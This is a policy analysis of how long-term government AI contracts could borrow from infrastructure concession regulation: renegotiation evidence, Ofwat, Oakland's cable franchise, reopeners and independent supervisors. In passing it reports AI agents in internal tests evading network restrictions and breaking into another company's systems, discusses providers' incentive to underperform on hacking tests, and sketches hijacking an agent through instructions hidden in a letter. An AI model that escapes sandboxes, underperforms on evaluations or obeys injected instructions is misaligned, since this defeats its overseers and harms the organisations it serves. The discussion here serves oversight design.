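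An expert panel decides technical disputes but does not monitor the firm between disputes. Chile has one for electricity, made up of seven engineers, economists and lawyers. In a price dispute, it must adopt one side's figure rather than a compromise, which discourages both sides from making extreme claims. A similar panel could decide whether an AI model's accuracy had fallen from 98% to 95%, but someone else would have to notice the fall.

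*Granting and Renegotiating* (Guasch 2004) compares more than 900 Latin American and Caribbean concessions by the legal basis of their regulation. Governments and firms renegotiated 17% of the contracts when a law set the regulatory framework, 28% when a decree did and 40% when only the contract did. Guasch argues that new governments find laws harder to overturn. The figures are simple averages, though, and sectors with regulatory laws may have had fewer disputes for other reasons.

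### The evidence from 307 concessions

Guasch, Laffont and Straub studied 307 water and transport concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico between 1989 and 2000. They counted a contract change as a renegotiation if it was substantial and the contract had not provided for it. The parties renegotiated 162 of the concessions. Governments started 94 of these renegotiations, firms started 53, and the two sides started 15 together.

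The parties later renegotiated 72 of the 180 contracts awarded when a regulator existed (40%), and 90 of the 127 awarded without one (71%).

Governments that set up regulators early may also have written better contracts or managed them more honestly, so the gap of 31 percentage points may overstate what the regulators achieved. To separate these effects, Guasch and his co-authors estimated the chance of renegotiation in each year while controlling for price rules, recessions, elections and the quality of the bureaucracy. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008), which covers renegotiations that firms started, found that having a regulator clearly lowered the chance. Guasch's work on the wider set of concessions puts the effect at 20 to 40 percentage points, the largest of any factor he tested.

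The effect on renegotiations that governments started was about half as large and much less certain. In five of their six most careful estimates, Guasch and colleagues found that a regulator reduced the yearly chance of such a renegotiation by 1.4 to 3 percentage points. The sixth estimate was 7.5 points, and it is the only one distinguishable from zero. Governments started a renegotiation in about 7.4% of concession-years in the sample, so a 7.5-point reduction would be very large.

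The study's figures imply that a regulator reduced government-led renegotiation only where corruption scored below about 2.7 on a six-point index, on which a higher score means less corruption. The sample average was 2.9. A regulator therefore seems to have restrained governments mainly where corruption was worse than average, which is also where a firm most needs protection from its grantor.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence for independent regulators. First, its statistical correction for self-selection covers contract terms such as price caps, but not the decision to create a regulator, which the study treats as unrelated to the risk of renegotiation. Second, the regulator was part of a ministry in 293 of the 306 cases with data. The parties renegotiated none of the other 13, but that is too few to prove much. Guasch also found that his measure of a regulator's autonomy gave unstable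 results, partly because so few regulators were independent. The evidence therefore supports having a specialised office in place before signing, but it is much weaker on whether that office must be independent.

### Ofwat and Thames Water

English water is a hard case for independent regulation, because the government decided to abolish the regulator even though it had most of the right features. Parliament created Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, when it privatised the industry in 1989. The water companies fund Ofwat through licence fees, and ministers may dismiss its board members only for incapacity or misbehaviour. It can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover.

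Every five years each water company submits a plan to Ofwat, which then limits what the company may charge and sets targets for leaks, supply interruptions, sewer flooding and other failures. For most targets, a company must lower its bills by a set amount if it misses and may sometimes charge more if it does better. A company that rejects the settlement can ask for the competition authority to decide instead.

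Thames Water has missed many of its targets. In 2018 it agreed to return £120 million to customers over leaks, of which £55 million was an automatic penalty. In May 2025 Ofwat fined it a record £122.7 million, £104.5 million for failures in its sewage works and £18.2 million for dividends that its performance did not justify. By then the company owed more than £15 billion. That August Ofwat agreed to collect a fifth of the fine and defer the rest, and in 2026 the creditors trying to rescue the company wanted relief from further fines. Because the company was almost bankrupt, the fine had become one more claim on its money and no longer worked as it would have against a healthy company.

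Ofwat also relied heavily on what the companies reported. Southern Water manipulated its sewage samples between 2010 and 2017, but Ofwat imposed a £126 million package of penalties and rebates only in 2019. An independent commission led by Jon Cunliffe concluded in July 2025 that Ofwat relied too much on statistical comparisons between companies and knew too little about each one's equipment and finances. The commission also blamed governments for giving Ofwat conflicting priorities.

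The government accepted the main recommendation the same day. It will replace Ofwat with a single regulator that also takes over the water duties of the Drinking Water Inspectorate, the Environment Agency and Natural England. The new body will have engineers who inspect the companies' works. Ofwat keeps its powers until Parliament has created the replacement.

An AI regulator that relied on providers' own reports would have the same weakness. Anthropic's routine tests missed the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, so even an honest provider could have told a regulator at the time that it had found no problems.

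### What public AI bodies can see and order

Government AI testing bodies are the closest existing bodies to a regulator for frontier AI. Governments set them up to look for dangers, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and nobody has asked them to check whether a benefits office is getting the service it paid for.

| Body | Who controls it | What it can see | What it can order |
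|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Commerce Department | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing itself, though its department can impose export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Documents and models, by legal demand | Through the Commission, fixes, restrictions, withdrawal and fines |
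| Evaluators inside companies | The company grants their access | Much of what an employee can see | Nothing |

CAISI's findings carry weight because it is part of the Commerce Department, which has already used export controls against Anthropic. But its position there also makes it a poor choice to settle disputes, because the president controls CAISI, the Pentagon and the GSA. A provider in a contract dispute with one of these agencies would have little reason to trust another to be impartial.

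The British institute has a milder conflict of interest. Its parent department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their models in public services, so the same ministers promote the providers and oversee the testers.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or with access to its source code, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, 3% is about $2 billion, or 200 times the $10 million that a 10% deduction would have cost Anthropic on its Pentagon agreement.

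The AI Office is separate from any national ministry that buys a model, but it is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry. Its powers cover the duties in the AI Act, which excludes military and national security uses. A ministry could report a provider to the office for hiding a serious safety risk, but the office could not enforce a contract term requiring the provider to keep an old model running for six months.

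### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

The work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows why access matters. METR (2026) says that in March Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

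METR's October 2026 review covered a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, so a regulator with only the public report would have been too optimistic.

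METR could publish this criticism but could not make Anthropic improve its monitoring. It also saw only what the company chose to share. Evaluators working inside the company would see more, but the company could still end the arrangement if it disliked their conclusions.

Amodei's proposed legislation would go further than his voluntary commitment. In June he argued that the existing rules were not enough, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to have legal power to stop dangerous releases. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's framework would require each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient one. In November Amodei also proposed placing evaluators inside laboratories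 and giving the government power to block risky training. Under this plan the evaluators would inspect providers and the government would issue orders, so the government would again judge its own disputes with providers while also being their customer.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to give both powers to an outsider. They compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors and find that the evaluators lack pay that does not come from the company, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to act at the end of those steps.

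Their supervisor would be an independent team inside each laboratory with an employee's access. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A person who does not report to the chief executive could stop three kinds of action:

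- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents work outside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing

The first of these is the easiest to check, because computing power can be counted. The last would not have prevented the incident that Rosenbacke and colleagues use to justify it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Nobody had decided to let them out, so a supervisor would have had no decision to block. Engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The supervisor would also need the power to halt tests already under way, and enough staff to spot such a problem in less than two months.

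The independent body would have five to seven members with three-year terms, and only a majority of the others could remove a member. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the body's funding. If the three leading providers each paid the maximum, investors and other laboratories would have to provide the remaining 40%. Under these rules, the body would meet the tests on funding and dismissal better than most existing AI bodies do.

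The design is less convincing on expertise. The body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would not evaluate models or inspect weights, and it would reserve only one seat for AI safety research. Yet it would hear the most serious disputes, and only it could extend an emergency stop. A laboratory could fairly object to losing weeks of training on the word of a panel that can't assess the evidence. The paper calls for outside technical advice, which the body would need from the beginning. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.

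### Signing up and being covered

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract cannot bind a laboratory that refuses to sign it, and that even for those that sign, it "binds least when it matters most". A laboratory that could lose years of work to a required stop might withdraw, reorganise itself or move the work to another country. To discourage this, Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to insist on supervision. The stops would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to slow down alone.

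Banks once accepted supervision on similar terms. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments, inspected its members and could expel any that did not pass. Expulsion was a serious penalty because banks needed the clearing house to do business. No AI provider depends on such an institution, and few governments buy enough AI services to create one, but the US government could make supervision a condition of permission to release a model.

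A statute covers companies that would never sign a concession contract. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the largest developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. The law could cover, for example, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would apply to what a company does before it releases a model, including its internal use of AI agents, and would leave small firms alone. Its weakness is that a developer can spend little and still produce a strong model by copying methods that others paid to discover, as DeepSeek did.

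The strictest duties in California's 2025 law already depend on company size. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power must publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

A government that wanted a regulator for an AI concession would need rules in both statute and contract. A statute could give the regulator powers to inspect and fine every large developer, and the contract could add duties that matter only to one customer, such as keeping a tested model available for six months. The contract would also name the regulator, or a panel like Chile's, to settle disputes. A 1% levy on a contract worth $120 million a year would raise $1.2 million, enough for perhaps five specialists.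 Twenty agencies with similar contracts could together fund a regulator with $24 million a year.

A small country could not rely on its own statute in the same way, because a provider would lose little by leaving its market. It could join with other buyers to appoint a common regulator, as South Africa and Mozambique did when they signed the N4 contract together, or name arbitrators in a neutral country. The regulator or arbitrators could rule on a fee deduction, but they could not inspect a laboratory in California without the provider's consent. The contract would have to secure that consent before the government came to depend on the service.

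## Long contracts and rapid change in AI capability

The central objection to an AI concession is that it would fix duties for years on a product that its maker may replace before the first annual review. The governments behind the N4 could write standards for the road surface in 1997 and expect them to make sense 30 years later, because lorries and asphalt change slowly. An AI model stays at the frontier for only a few months.

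### How fast the models change

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, five months after Fable 5. Nine days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as Google's fourth model in seven weeks and ranked behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only that summer. At one generation every five months, a 30-year contract like the N4's would span 72 generations, and a five-year contract would span 12.

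Release dates can exaggerate the pace of progress, because some new versions are only slightly better, but scores on hard tests have also risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very difficult math problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the test could no longer distinguish the best models. A contract signed at the launch that required a score of 10% would have set a demanding target at first, but the target would have been meaningless 14 months later.

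Much government work needs far less ability than the latest models have. A new generation of models may make little difference to an office that drafts routine letters, but it will immediately affect a team defending a network against attackers who use those models.

### Demsetz, Williamson and Oakland's cable television

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they debated whether cities could auction monopolies instead of regulating them. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz argued that a town did not need a regulator even if a single firm could serve it most cheaply. The town could invite bids for the right to serve it and choose the firm that promised the lowest price. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, trace the idea to the English reformer Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 imagined contractors bidding to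 remove London's sewage for two pence a week per house.

Demsetz put aside what he called "irrelevant complications", such as equipment that lasts for decades and uncertainty about the future. One of his examples was the supply of car licence plates, where a firm that loses the contract can use its machines for something else.

Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that utilities could not ignore these complications. No contract can cover every future event, so a city that signs a long one will have to renegotiate later, when it has only one firm to bargain with. Richard Posner, a legal scholar who supported auctions, therefore suggested short contracts. If the current firm lost the next auction, the winner could buy its equipment at the original cost less depreciation.

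*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) argues against short contracts because the current firm has an advantage in every later auction. The firm can inflate the recorded cost of its equipment, especially if it bought from a related company, and dispute depreciation for years. Its employees also know the system, and rivals would have to win them over or train new ones.

Williamson's test case was Oakland, California, which in April 1970 invited bids to build a cable television network and run it for 15 years. Firms bid only on the monthly price of a basic service, System A. The city left the price of a wider service, System B, for later negotiation. Focus Cable, a local company, won with a bid of $1.70. The next bid was $3.48, and the large cable company Tele Promp Ter bid $5.95. Tele Promp Ter then agreed to finance Focus in return for an option on 80% of its shares,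 without disclosing why it would now accept less than a third of the price it had bid.

In March 1971 the city approved a price of $4.45 for System B, which brought the combined price of the two systems to $6.15. By November 1974, 770 of the 11,131 subscribers had the basic service alone, so only 7% paid the price that had won the auction.

Oakland had also specified the technology before anyone knew what customers wanted, requiring two cables that could each carry 32 channels. Construction ran late, fewer households subscribed than Focus had expected, and the city's estimate of the network's cost rose from $11.8 million to $18.7 million. In 1974 Focus asked for easier terms.

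The city had the right to terminate the contract or buy the network, and it could fine Focus $750 a day for the delay. Instead, it let Focus run a single cable, gave it more time, reduced the fines to a total of $36,000 and raised the monthly charge for an extra System A connection from $0.34 to $1.70. City staff feared complaints and lawsuits if they insisted on the original terms, and expected any other operator to offer less. Williamson adds that officials gain little from replacing a firm, since they would have to admit that they chose badly.

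Williamson accepted that Oakland had more trouble with its cable franchise than most cities. Crocker and Masten review studies that are more favorable to auctions. Robin Prager found adequate competition and few broken promises in most of 92 Massachusetts communities, and Mark Zupan found that prices were lower where more firms had bid. But of 3,516 communities, only seven had replaced their cable company when the contract came up for renewal. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that London Underground tendered a 30-year contract for its power network without Oakland's problems. This result is encouraging for the use of auctions, but it is a weak guide to AI because electricity cables change slowly.

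*Cable TV Franchises as Barriers to Video Competition* (Hazlett 2007) argues that cities' contracts with cable companies had done little to restrain prices, and that a new technology, satellite television, eventually weakened the cable monopoly by giving viewers an alternative. An exclusive AI contract could similarly outlast the shortage of good models that justified it.

Williamson thought auctions could work where the losing firm can use its equipment elsewhere, as with lorries and aircraft. An AI provider meets this condition because it can switch its chips and general model to other customers the next day. The incumbent's advantage that worried him would instead build up as the customer's staff and records become tied to one provider's agents. Re-tendering should therefore be much easier for an office that sends claims to a model than for one whose agents run a whole department's records.

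### How often the parties rewrite concessions

Guasch collected data on about 1,000 infrastructure concessions granted in Latin America and the Caribbean between the mid-1980s and 2000. The parties renegotiated 54.7% of the transport concessions and 74.4% of the water concessions. The average renegotiation came 2.2 years after the award, although most of the contracts were meant to last 15 to 30 years. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) updated the rates to 78% in transport and 87% in water, and the average time from award to renegotiation to about a year.

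Chile's Ministry of Public Works awarded 50 concessions between 1992 and 2005, and by 2006 the parties had renegotiated 47 of them. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014) report in *Renegotiations* that a quarter of all the money invested came through these renegotiations. The problem also occurs in richer countries. Three of the four motorway concessions that France awarded in the early 1970s went bankrupt after the 1973 oil shock, and the government rescued them.

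Roads and water pipes changed little over these years, so new technology explains few of the renegotiations. The parties rewrote contracts because of bad forecasts, elections, economic crises and poor drafting. An AI concession would face all of these as well as rapid technical change.

Competition may offer some protection against renegotiation. In Guasch's original data, the parties renegotiated only 9.7% of electricity concessions, which he attributes partly to governments having other suppliers to turn to. But the 2014 update puts the rate at 41%, so this protection is less reliable than it first looked. A government choosing among three leading AI providers would have the same advantage mainly at the start of the contract.

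### Who gains, and why low bids invite renegotiation

Firms requested 61% of the renegotiations in Guasch's data, governments 26%, and the two sides together the rest. But governments started more than half of the renegotiations in the five-country study of 307 concessions. The outcomes in Guasch's data favoured firms more clearly. Prices rose in 62% of cases and fell in 19%. Firms got more time to make promised investments in 69% and a longer contract in 38%.

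The way a government chooses the winner also affects how often a concession is renegotiated. The parties renegotiated 60% of concessions that went to the bidder with the lowest price, but only 11% of those that went to the bidder offering the government the largest payment. A firm that has already paid a large sum has more to lose by threatening to leave. Contracts that governments negotiated directly with one firm rarely changed either, probably because the firm had secured generous terms at the start.

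Suppose a ministry wants an AI service for five years, and the service costs $10 million a month to provide. One bidder asks for $10 million a month. A rival bids $8 million and wins, planning to demand $11 million after a year, when the ministry's staff can no longer work without the model. The rival loses $24 million in the first year. If the ministry gives in, the rival earns $48 million over the next four years and finishes $24 million ahead. If the ministry holds it to the contract, it loses $120 million in total.

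The low bid therefore pays only if the chance that the ministry gives in is above five in six. But if the rival can walk away after the first year, a refusal costs it only $24 million, and the threshold falls to one in two. A performance bond of $48 million, which the rival would forfeit by leaving, raises the threshold to three in four. If governments usually give in, as Oakland did, the auction favors the firm best at renegotiating.

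Since a 2010 reform, Chile's government has had to put additional work out to tender and exclude the current firm, while an independent panel reviews renegotiations. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2020) report in *Public–Private Partnerships* that changes during construction added 26.1% to the initial investment in highways before the reform and 0.7% after it. A ministry could similarly tender any new task for AI agents that the original contract did not cover. Excluding the current provider would be too strict with so few leading firms, but making it compete would stop it from setting its own price.

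### Clauses that plan for change

A reopener obliges the parties to revise stated terms at a set date or after a stated event. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, includes reopeners in its price controls for network companies to deal with costs that nobody could estimate at the start, including some cybersecurity costs. The European Union's concessions directive lets the parties make such changes without a new tender if the original contract described them in "clear, precise and unequivocal" terms. A clause promising to "review the contract as AI develops" would probably fail that test.

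Price reviews follow a timetable, such as Ofwat's five-year cycle for water. Guasch advises governments to refuse a first review for at least five years unless an event named in the contract occurs, so that firms cannot use an early review to escape a low bid. Several Latin American countries have passed laws that freeze renegotiation for the first three years or more. In frontier AI, three years would cover about seven generations of models, so a freeze could sensibly protect the notice period or the rules on data, but not an accuracy target.

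Change-in-law clauses set out who pays when new legislation raises costs. The firm usually bears the cost of laws that affect every business, such as a higher minimum wage, and the government pays for laws aimed at the project or its industry. An AI contract would also need to cover orders from other governments, because the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter interrupted service in countries that had not changed their own laws.

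The length of the contract can also adjust automatically. In a present-value-of-revenue contract for a road, firms bid the total revenue they need, discounted to its value at the start, and the concession ends when the winner has collected that amount. If traffic is low, the firm keeps the road for longer. Engel and colleagues found that the parties renegotiated these contracts significantly less than fixed-term ones in Chile. The government can also end such a contract early by paying the firm the rest of its bid.

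Having providers bid on the total revenue they will receive could help when a version of a model is built for one classified network. If the provider bids $40 million and has received $25 million when the government wants to stop, the government owes $15 million, and the two sides need not argue about the value of an outdated model. The method suits roads because the firm cannot control how many people drive. But an AI provider decides when to release the successor that makes its older version unattractive, so the contract should reduce the final payment if the provider retires the version itself.

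### The French rules on changing a contract

Under French law, the state can change a public service contract without the firm's consent. In an early case, the town of Deville-lès-Rouen had given a gas company the exclusive right to light the town and later wanted electric light, which the contract did not mention. In 1902 the Conseil d'État let the town use an electricity firm, but only if the gas company, after formal notice, refused to provide electric light on the terms the electricity firm had accepted.

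A ministry's AI contract could give the provider 60 days to match a rival's model that did a task much better. If the provider failed to do so, the ministry could buy the rival's model for that task, and the provider would keep the rest of the work.

In 1910 France's Conseil d'État ruled that the state could order Marseille's tram company to run more trams than its contract required. The company could claim compensation if the order upset the contract's finances. This power covers how the firm runs the service but not the agreed price, and the state cannot use it to turn the contract into a different one. A ministry could probably use it to require a newer version of a model that the provider already sells, and would have to compensate the provider if that version cost, for example, $2 million a month more to run. The ministry could not order the provider to develop a version that doesn't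 yet exist.

A ministry's power to change the contract unilaterally is also dangerous in an AI concession, because the ministry might use it to remove a use such as mass surveillance from the agreed list of restricted uses. The provider could argue that this changed the nature of the contract, but the ministry might use the model that way for years before a court ruled. French courts recognize this power as a general rule, even where the contract does not mention it, so a clause excluding it might fail. The legislature should protect the list by statute.

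Another French doctrine, *imprévision*, protects a firm when an unforeseeable event outside the parties' control upsets the contract's finances, as in the 1916 ruling on Bordeaux's gas company. The firm must keep the service running. In a 1932 case about the trams of Cherbourg, the court added that if the damage is permanent, either side may ask a judge to end the contract.

An AI provider could hardly use this doctrine to escape its duties when a better model appears, since everyone signing a contract in 2026 expects that to happen. It might have a claim if a war caused a sudden shortage of chips.

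### One contract through three generations of models

Suppose a ministry signs a five-year contract for an AI model at $10 million a month. The model checks benefit claims, and the ministry's security team uses it to find and fix software flaws. On the ministry's secret test, the first model gets 90% of claims right. A second model, which arrives in month 6, gets 96%, and a third, which arrives in month 12, gets 99%. The third model can also break into computer systems without human help.

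The table shows how four versions of the contract would perform.

| Version | First model, at signing | Second model, month 6 | Third model, month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duties for five years | Clear and easy to enforce | Breaks: the provider can keep supplying the first model | No rules on the new hacking ability |
| One-year terms with re-tendering | Works, but gives little reason to build an adapted version | The ministry waits until month 12 | Partly breaks: bidders were tested on the second generation |
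| Duty to supply the newest public model | Works | Works after a side-by-side test | Breaks: the public version may block the security team's work |
| Reopener when a rival model leads by five points | Works if the ministry has already built its test | Works: the gap is six points | Breaks: the gap is only three points |

Under fixed duties, the service first falls behind on quality and then becomes overpriced. If the market price of work at the first model's standard halved every year, the ministry would pay $600 million over five years for a service it could have bought for about $170 million. The ministry could make no deduction, because the provider would meet its 90% target throughout.

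Re-tendering every year brings the price down, but it can strengthen the current provider's position. If moving to a rival costs the ministry $6 million in retraining and new software, the rival must be $500,000 a month cheaper to win a one-year contract, but only $100,000 a month cheaper to win a five-year one. Tendering is also slow, so if the ministry tests bids in month 8, it compares second-generation models for a contract that starts when the third generation arrives. The ministry could let the winner supply a newer model if that model first passes the same test.

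A second provider that already handles 5% of the work as a precaution against failure also reduces both problems, because it needs less preparation and the ministry can compare new models as they appear. This maintains some competition during the contract, which neither Demsetz's single auction nor Posner's repeated auctions would do.

A duty to supply the provider's newest public model can be written without predicting progress. It is the simplest of the four versions and probably the best for ordinary office work. But "newest public model" becomes unclear when a provider releases the same underlying model in two forms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public form might refuse the security team's requests, while the less restricted one might go only to approved customers. And if the provider falls behind its rivals, even its newest model may be a poor choice.

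The reopener in the table fails because scores cannot rise above 100%, so the gap between models' scores shrinks even as the models improve. A rule that reopens the terms whenever mistakes fall by at least half would work better. It would apply both times, because the second model makes 60% fewer mistakes than the first and the third makes 75% fewer than the second.

Even this trigger becomes less reliable as the test becomes too easy. If a fourth model halved the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test of 2,000 claims for each model would often miss the difference, because the gap is only about 1.8 times its standard error. The ministry would need more claims or harder ones, so the contract should say who may replace the test and how.

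If the parties have 60 days to agree and a panel then has 28 days to rule, the new terms might not be decided until 88 days after the trigger, nearly halfway to the next model's release. Prices should therefore follow the provider's public price list automatically, and the reopener should cover matters that no formula can settle.

### New targets and new dangers

The rise from 90% to 96% in the example only makes the old target too easy. The ministry loses money and gets worse service than it could have, but everyone can see what the new target should be. The third model's hacking ability changes how much harm a failure could cause.

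Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking control of the ministry's AI agent by hiding instructions in a claimant's letter. With the first model, the attacker could steal only the files the agent was reading, causing $1 million of damage. With the third, the attacker could also use the agent to break into the tax database, causing $200 million of damage. The expected loss rises from $10,000 a year to $2 million, even though the third model is better at checking claims. A security duty or performance bond that suited the first model would be far too weak for the third.

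The danger can also rise while the ministry's own model stays the same. Criminals may use a newer model, including an open-weight one, to attack a service that was safe when the contract was signed. A clause for reopening the contract's security terms should therefore depend on what the best available models can do, not only on what the contracted model can do.

A new model with ordinary improvements can go live once it passes the ministry's test, and the parties can settle any price dispute later. If the new model has a dangerous new ability, the ministry should stay on the previous model until someone outside the contract has approved the new one and its safeguards. This works only if the provider's duty of continuity requires it to keep the previous model running in the meantime.

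The two kinds of test also need different testers. A provider wants its model to score well on tests of its claimed benefits, so it has a reason to try hard on the ministry's secret test. It would prefer a low score on hacking, because a high one brings delay and stricter duties. Outside testers should therefore run the hacking tests. They should run some of them on a version that does not refuse requests, since a model that declines to attack a system may still be able to do so.

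A law or a regulator should set non-negotiable limits on models' biological capabilities for every customer, and the contract should require the provider to follow them. If a model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, most of the possible victims would be people outside the contract. The ministry might accept that risk in return for a lower fee, and the provider might accept it to keep the customer.

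### Whether flexible terms still bind anyone

A contract that adjusts to every new model could end up requiring nothing. A reopener clause that only requires the parties to negotiate is especially weak. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a bare agreement to negotiate is not enforceable in English law, because either side may walk away.

The contract should therefore state what happens if talks fail. If the old terms continue, the provider has a strong reason to delay, since it can keep supplying an outdated model at the old price. If the ministry may instead leave without paying compensation, and the provider must support it for six months while it moves, a provider that delays could lose its customer. A panel that works like Chile's electricity panel would also push both sides towards reasonable terms.

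Some duties can stay the same for the whole contract, even as the model changes. A provider can give six months' notice, return the government's data, report incidents and respect the list of restricted uses whether its model gets 90% of claims right or 99%. But accuracy targets, prices and the details of safeguards need regular revision, and a ministry that tries to fix them for five years will end up renegotiating them anyway, without an agreed procedure.

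The government must be bound too. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied telephone companies in several countries and found, according to Crocker and Masten, that private firms kept investing under flexible regulation only where courts and other institutions restrained the regulator. Where those restraints were missing, a rigid licence did more to encourage investment. An AI provider is less exposed than a telephone company because it can sell its general model to others, but it would need similar protection before building a version that only one government can use. Guasch and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about how disputes will end adds two to four percentage points to a project's cost of capital.

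According to George Priest's history, which Crocker and Masten also review, American cities in the nineteenth century first tried to control gas, water and tram companies with detailed contracts lasting 20 to 50 years. When the contracts failed to keep up with new conditions, the cities wrote more general agreements and let council committees or arbitrators decide prices and performance over time. Williamson concluded that long utility contracts under uncertainty come to differ from regulation mainly in name.

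The terms of an adjustable AI concession would likewise bind the provider only as far as people keep them up to date and check compliance. From the first day, the ministry would need staff to run its test on each new model and money for outside testers. Oakland's staff did not propose spending about $10,750 on engineers to test whether Focus met the technical standards until late 1974, after the city had rewritten the contract.
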